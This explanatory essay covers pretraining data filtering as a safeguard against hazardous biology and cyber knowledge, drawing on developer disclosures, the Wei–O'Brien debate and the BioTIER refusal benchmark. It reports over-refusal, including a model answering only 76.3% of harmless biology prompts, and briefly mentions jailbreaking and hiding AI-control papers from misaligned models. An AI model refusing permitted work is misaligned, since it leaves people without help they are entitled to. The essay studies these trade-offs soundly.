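When OpenAI released an open-weight model in 2025, it wrote that it had removed harmful content from the pretraining data, particularly hazardous biology, by reusing filters from its commercial model GPT-4o. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this from the model card, the developer's description of the model. The filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material, so they appear to be topic filters. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has described OpenAI's results with filtering as negative and called for more transparent research.

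Anthropic has published Chen and colleagues' filtering experiment, but it is less specific about how it filters training data for the models it releases. *Claude Fable 5*, its system card from June 2026, mentions several ways of cleaning and filtering training data, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean sorting text by how dangerous it is, but it could also mean sorting by quality or language.

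The evidence on Google and Meta is second-hand. Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. But they say this while discussing toxic text, so it doesn't establish that all of these companies filter out hazardous knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites some of the same documents for the stronger claim that developers widely use filtering to remove information with dangerous uses.

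Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the Bergson paper, told Fortune that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter thoroughly but avoid giving details about how they do it. She attributed this to competition and copyright concerns. To judge a filter, outsiders would need to know at least how much text it removed and how the model scored with and without filtering.

### Models that anyone can download

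Filtering matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove any safeguard that a developer adds later. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed data related to cybersecurity from the training corpus and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but tried to preserve general coding skills. The company said it didn't want to release weights that would advance what AI models can do in hacking.

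Moonshot is unusual in reporting the effect of its measures. On its internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without them. If the score is the share of tasks solved, the measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still solved about nine-tenths as many tasks. K3.1 Pro also outperformed Moonshot's previous model. The comparison can't separate the effect of filtering the corpus from that of removing the practice tasks.

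O'Brien called these results weak. In October 2026 he wrote that he worried about companies treating filtering as a robust solution for open-weight models, since attackers can still fine-tune a model or put the missing information in its prompt. He also thought his own paper might have been too optimistic. In 2025 he had given little weight to attackers who already have the relevant documents, because chatbots then added little to what such people could do alone. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents helped with his own research.

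Developers of biology models have left whole categories of data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, left out the genomes of all viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. The makers of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* calls filtering the safeguard of choice for this kind of model.

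Filtering made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but hardly any worse for other proteins. Another team fine-tuned Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its training data and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But no one has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so it isn't clear how much ability the filter had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

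These developers had little need for attribution, because public databases already label sequences by organism.

None of these developers reports trying to remove individual facts by tracing them to training documents. They disclose little about their methods, so some may have tried it without saying so.

### Anthropic's reasons for not relying on filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a post on X why the company had decided against filtering as its answer to chemical and biological weapons. He began with its main attraction. If a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, the developer needn't worry about people tricking it into answering (jailbreaking) or stealing its weights. He then gave several reasons why Anthropic had not found it the right fit:

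- Removing only very specific information, such as text directly about chemical and biological weapons, had relatively small effects on the model's abilities in these areas.
- Broader filtering had mixed results.
- More research might have improved the results, but would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic wasn't sure that the reduction in risk would be worth this loss.
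- Models increasingly look things up instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic tried filtering this material too, but it did not give enough assurance.

Anthropic instead favours Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs against written rules. Wei argued that they offer strong protection and are easier to adapt when a new threat or jailbreak appears. Chen and colleagues had used the same kind of classifier to filter training data, so the two approaches differ more in where the classifier is applied than in how it recognises dangerous text.

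Wei thought filtering might make more sense for material with few legitimate uses, or for papers on how to control AI systems, which a misaligned model might exploit.

His post gave no numbers, and the effects he called relatively small may not conflict with Anthropic's published experiment. Chen and colleagues' one-third reduction was a drop of only 2.9 percentage points, so it can sound large or small depending on whether it is stated in relative or absolute terms.

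Another participant in the discussion of Wei's post said that Anthropic had already filtered some CBRN text out of the training data for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic wanted to keep the model below the level of ability at which its policy requires stricter protections, but it could not conclude that it had succeeded. A filter might remove a good deal of knowledge and still fail to meet this standard, especially if the model can search the web.

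Anthropic's recent releases fit Wei's account. Its most capable models have gone only to selected partners. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and used it in a programme for defending against cyberattacks. Its successor, Mythos 5, has the same weights as the generally available Fable 5. Anthropic says the difference is that Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Any knowledge in Mythos 5 is therefore also in the weights of Fable 5.

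### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien replied in 2026 that Wei's account was useful but that people needed more evidence before changing their minds about filtering. He asked:

- How much useful knowledge of neighbouring subjects did the models lose for a given reduction in dangerous abilities?
- Was the filter a simple word list or a system with several stages?
- Did Anthropic replace the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, or fine-tune the models on safe material to make up for the loss?
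- Did it use textbook-style questions such as WMDP, or practical tasks designed by experts?
- Did it run all these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

The choices behind these questions could change the result. O'Brien thought replacing the flagged documents was particularly important. He believed that adding general biology in their place had prevented most of the damage in his team's experiment, though the published comparison can't confirm this.

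The type of test could also explain much of the disagreement. O'Brien's evidence came mainly from multiple-choice questions given to a fairly small model, while Anthropic has to consider much larger models that can carry out research over many steps. A filter could lower a small model's WMDP-Bio score to near chance but do little to stop a large model from finding and using the same information.

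O'Brien agreed that simple filters would struggle to be precise, but suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. The people who need advanced knowledge of dangerous biology are a small group of scientists, so a developer could make two versions of its model:

1. Pretrain a single model on filtered data.
2. Turn one copy into the general version, for more than 99% of users. It might be useful up to about the first year of a PhD in the filtered subjects.
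3. Train another copy further on the removed data, and give it only to people who register in advance, such as biologists.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each filtered dataset produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Offering two versions would mean training two models, which Anthropic considers too expensive for frontier models. But O'Brien's plan shares most of the training between the versions. Rathi and Radford also expect that a developer could add the missing knowledge back reasonably efficiently, because most of filtering's effect appears early in training. No one has shown how well this works in a model as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

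Anthropic presents another solution, the form of gradient routing that Roland and colleagues tested against filtering. Each sensitive subject gets its own removable module, so with four subjects, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for modules or filtering to separate.

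Others in the discussion questioned whether even a perfect filter would help. If a model can find the missing information on the web, the developer still has to train it not to misuse what it finds, or monitor what it does. If those safeguards work, filtering seems unnecessary. This argument is serious for a company that runs its models on its own servers, but much weaker for open-weight models, because users can remove the monitoring and undo the training. O'Brien similarly argued that developers of closed models can debate the trade-off only because they have other safeguards.

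### What the exchange means for fact tracing

Wei's remark about very specific information concerned a narrow content filter, which selected documents directly about weapons. These aren't necessarily the ones the model learned the most from, so his remark may not count against fact tracing, even though tracing also removes a small amount of text.

Suppose a developer wants a model that can't explain how to make croissants, and removes every page about croissants. The model may still do quite well, for at least three reasons:

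- **Missed copies.** Some croissant recipes got past the filter, for example because they used another name.
- **Other sources.** The important steps also appear in pages about Danish pastries, which the filter never looked for.
- **General skill.** The model knows enough about yeast, butter and folding dough to work out a recipe.

Tracing might help in the first two cases, because it could find recipes and pastry pages that a search for croissants had missed. In the third case, the influential documents would be thousands of ordinary pages about baking, each with a small effect. Removing enough of them to have an effect would make the model worse at baking in general, just as a broad topic filter would.

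Wei predicted that Anthropic would have to remove a very broad range of science, which suggests something like the third case. If he is right, better document selection can't solve the problem. But he didn't describe an experiment that distinguishes between the explanations, and the small effect of narrow filtering fits all of them.

Both sides were also discussing abilities rather than single facts. Helping someone make a weapon takes many facts, along with practical judgement and troubleshooting. Developers could use a traced list to remove one crucial measurement and hardly change the model's score on a broad test of these abilities. Whether that would make the model safer depends on how hard the measurement is to find or work out, which neither Wei nor O'Brien addressed.

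### Proposals to choose data by influence

Chen and colleagues suggest attribution as a possible next step after content filters, as do Rathi and Radford. Rathi and Radford's concern about labelling may make this more urgent. They labelled their data with language models far more capable than the ones they were training. As models improve, a stronger model to label the data becomes harder to find, and the most advanced developers may have none. They therefore want to study methods that use what the model itself has learned. These include attribution and also gradient routing, and gradient routing might avoid the need to filter at all.

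The most practical advice comes from Quirke and colleagues, who generally recommend the method closest to MAGIC that a team's time and computing budget allow. They suggest using MAGIC-like methods for biosecurity and also for filtering out knowledge that makes a model aware of itself.

One suggested way to reduce the computation needed for tracing is to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to an existing model, and trace facts using the adapter. Because this requires an existing model, it suits fine-tuning better than pretraining from scratch. Averaging the results of several training runs could improve accuracy, but it multiplies the already very large amount of computation.

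These proposals all involve choosing a broad ability, usually represented by a test, and finding text that improves it, so none of them is really fact tracing. This avoids having to list every dangerous fact, but loses some of the precision that makes tracing attractive.

### A proposal to remove only the most dangerous biology

The proposal that comes closest to a list of dangerous facts does not use attribution. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, argue that only a tiny fraction of biology could contribute to a catastrophe, and that developers should restrict this part while leaving the rest available. Their benchmark has 542 prompts in three tiers:

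| Tier | Contents | Prompts | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very narrow set of the highest-risk topics | 249 | Remove from pretraining data and refuse to discuss, except with researchers checking the safeguards |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | 149 | Allow for verified scientists with institutional oversight |
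| Related Biology | Harmless biology, including basic information about risky subjects | 144 | Allow for everyone |

This is the kind of narrow removal that Wei said had relatively small effects. Marshall and colleagues asked 52 existing models the questions and recorded whether each model refused, but they did not train a model to test removal. Their case for removing the top tier therefore rests on how dangerous the information is, not on evidence that removing it works. They also want models to refuse these requests, so removal would not be the only safeguard.

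The refusal results show how hard it is to draw the boundary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the prompts in the two restricted tiers, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of its mistakes on harmless prompts were close to the boundary. Marshall and colleagues describe the threshold as a gradient, not a solid line, and a developer filtering training data would have to choose a cut-off along the same gradient.

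Developers can correct a badly placed boundary much more easily in a refusal system than in a pretraining filter. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July 2026, weeks after the first test, its refusal rate on the restricted prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its refusal rate on harmless prompts had changed little. Most of the change seems to have come from new safeguards around the model. To correct a pretraining filter, a developer has to retrain the model, or at least train it further. This supports Wei's point about adaptability, though refusal rates can also fall, as GPT-5.5's did by 15 points over a similar period.

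BioTIER can't show whether a developer's data filter worked, because it records whether a model gives a substantive answer, not whether the answer is correct. A filtered model that invents a useless protocol would get the same result as a model that gives a working one. The larger version of OpenAI's open-weight model refused 47.1% of the restricted prompts, but this figure doesn't show whether its answers to the rest were correct.

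The results also suggest a limit on what any single developer can achieve, because a person who can't get an answer from a carefully filtered model can try another one. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model, usually answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a common minimum standard. Such a standard would be useful whether developers enforced it by refusal, a topic filter or tracing.

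### Writing and guarding a list of facts

BioTIER also gives an idea of how much work compiling a list for fact tracing would take. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts by hand, and every prompt passed three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues then looked for gaps and added more prompts. They acknowledge that experts' judgements about risk are partly subjective and that the set will need regular revision as new risks emerge.

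Tracing would need even more detail. A full answer to one BioTIER prompt could contain dozens of separate facts, and the developer would need a query for each, including the correct answer, such as "1937" for the opening of the Golden Gate Bridge. For a hazardous subject, the developer would have to compile correct answers to dangerous questions, which would be more useful to an attacker than the questions alone.

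Experts can also overlook things. For each of the four most cautious models, one theme in BioTIER's top tier accounted for more than 40% of the restricted prompts the model answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme. Developers had evidently left a large gap in their safeguards, and experts listing facts to trace could leave a similar one. A topic filter might still catch text about an overlooked fact because the text belongs to the unwanted subject, but tracing would have no query for finding it.

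Anyone who writes such a list has to keep it secret. Marshall and colleagues share their data only on request, with organisations that have a record in AI safety research. They also withhold the name of the theme that most models answer. Quirke and colleagues didn't release the final products of their biology experiment, even though it used WMDP questions, which are meant to be safe to publish.

An outside organisation could write and guard a single list of hazardous facts for several developers. But to calculate influence scores, someone has to run the queries through the developer's model and compare the results with its training data. Either the developer gets the list, or the organisation gets access to the model and training data, which companies are reluctant to share. Even if the organisation returned only the names of the documents to delete, the developer might be able to work out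 a fact by reading the documents ranked highest for it. An attacker who stole the ranking would also learn which sources are most useful.

Topic filters involve some sensitive material too, such as the harmful test documents and the list of names that Chen and colleagues used. But a developer can train a classifier largely on published papers, and a word list shows which subjects are dangerous without stating the dangerous facts themselves. The developer also doesn't need to know every dangerous fact in advance.

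A developer could avoid writing down the dangerous facts by tracing from safer questions on the same subject, as Quirke and colleagues did. This would work only if the text that influences the model's safe answers also influences its dangerous ones. A paper might influence both, but a document that contains one rare and dangerous detail might have almost no influence on the safe answers, and tracing would then miss the document the developer most needed to remove.
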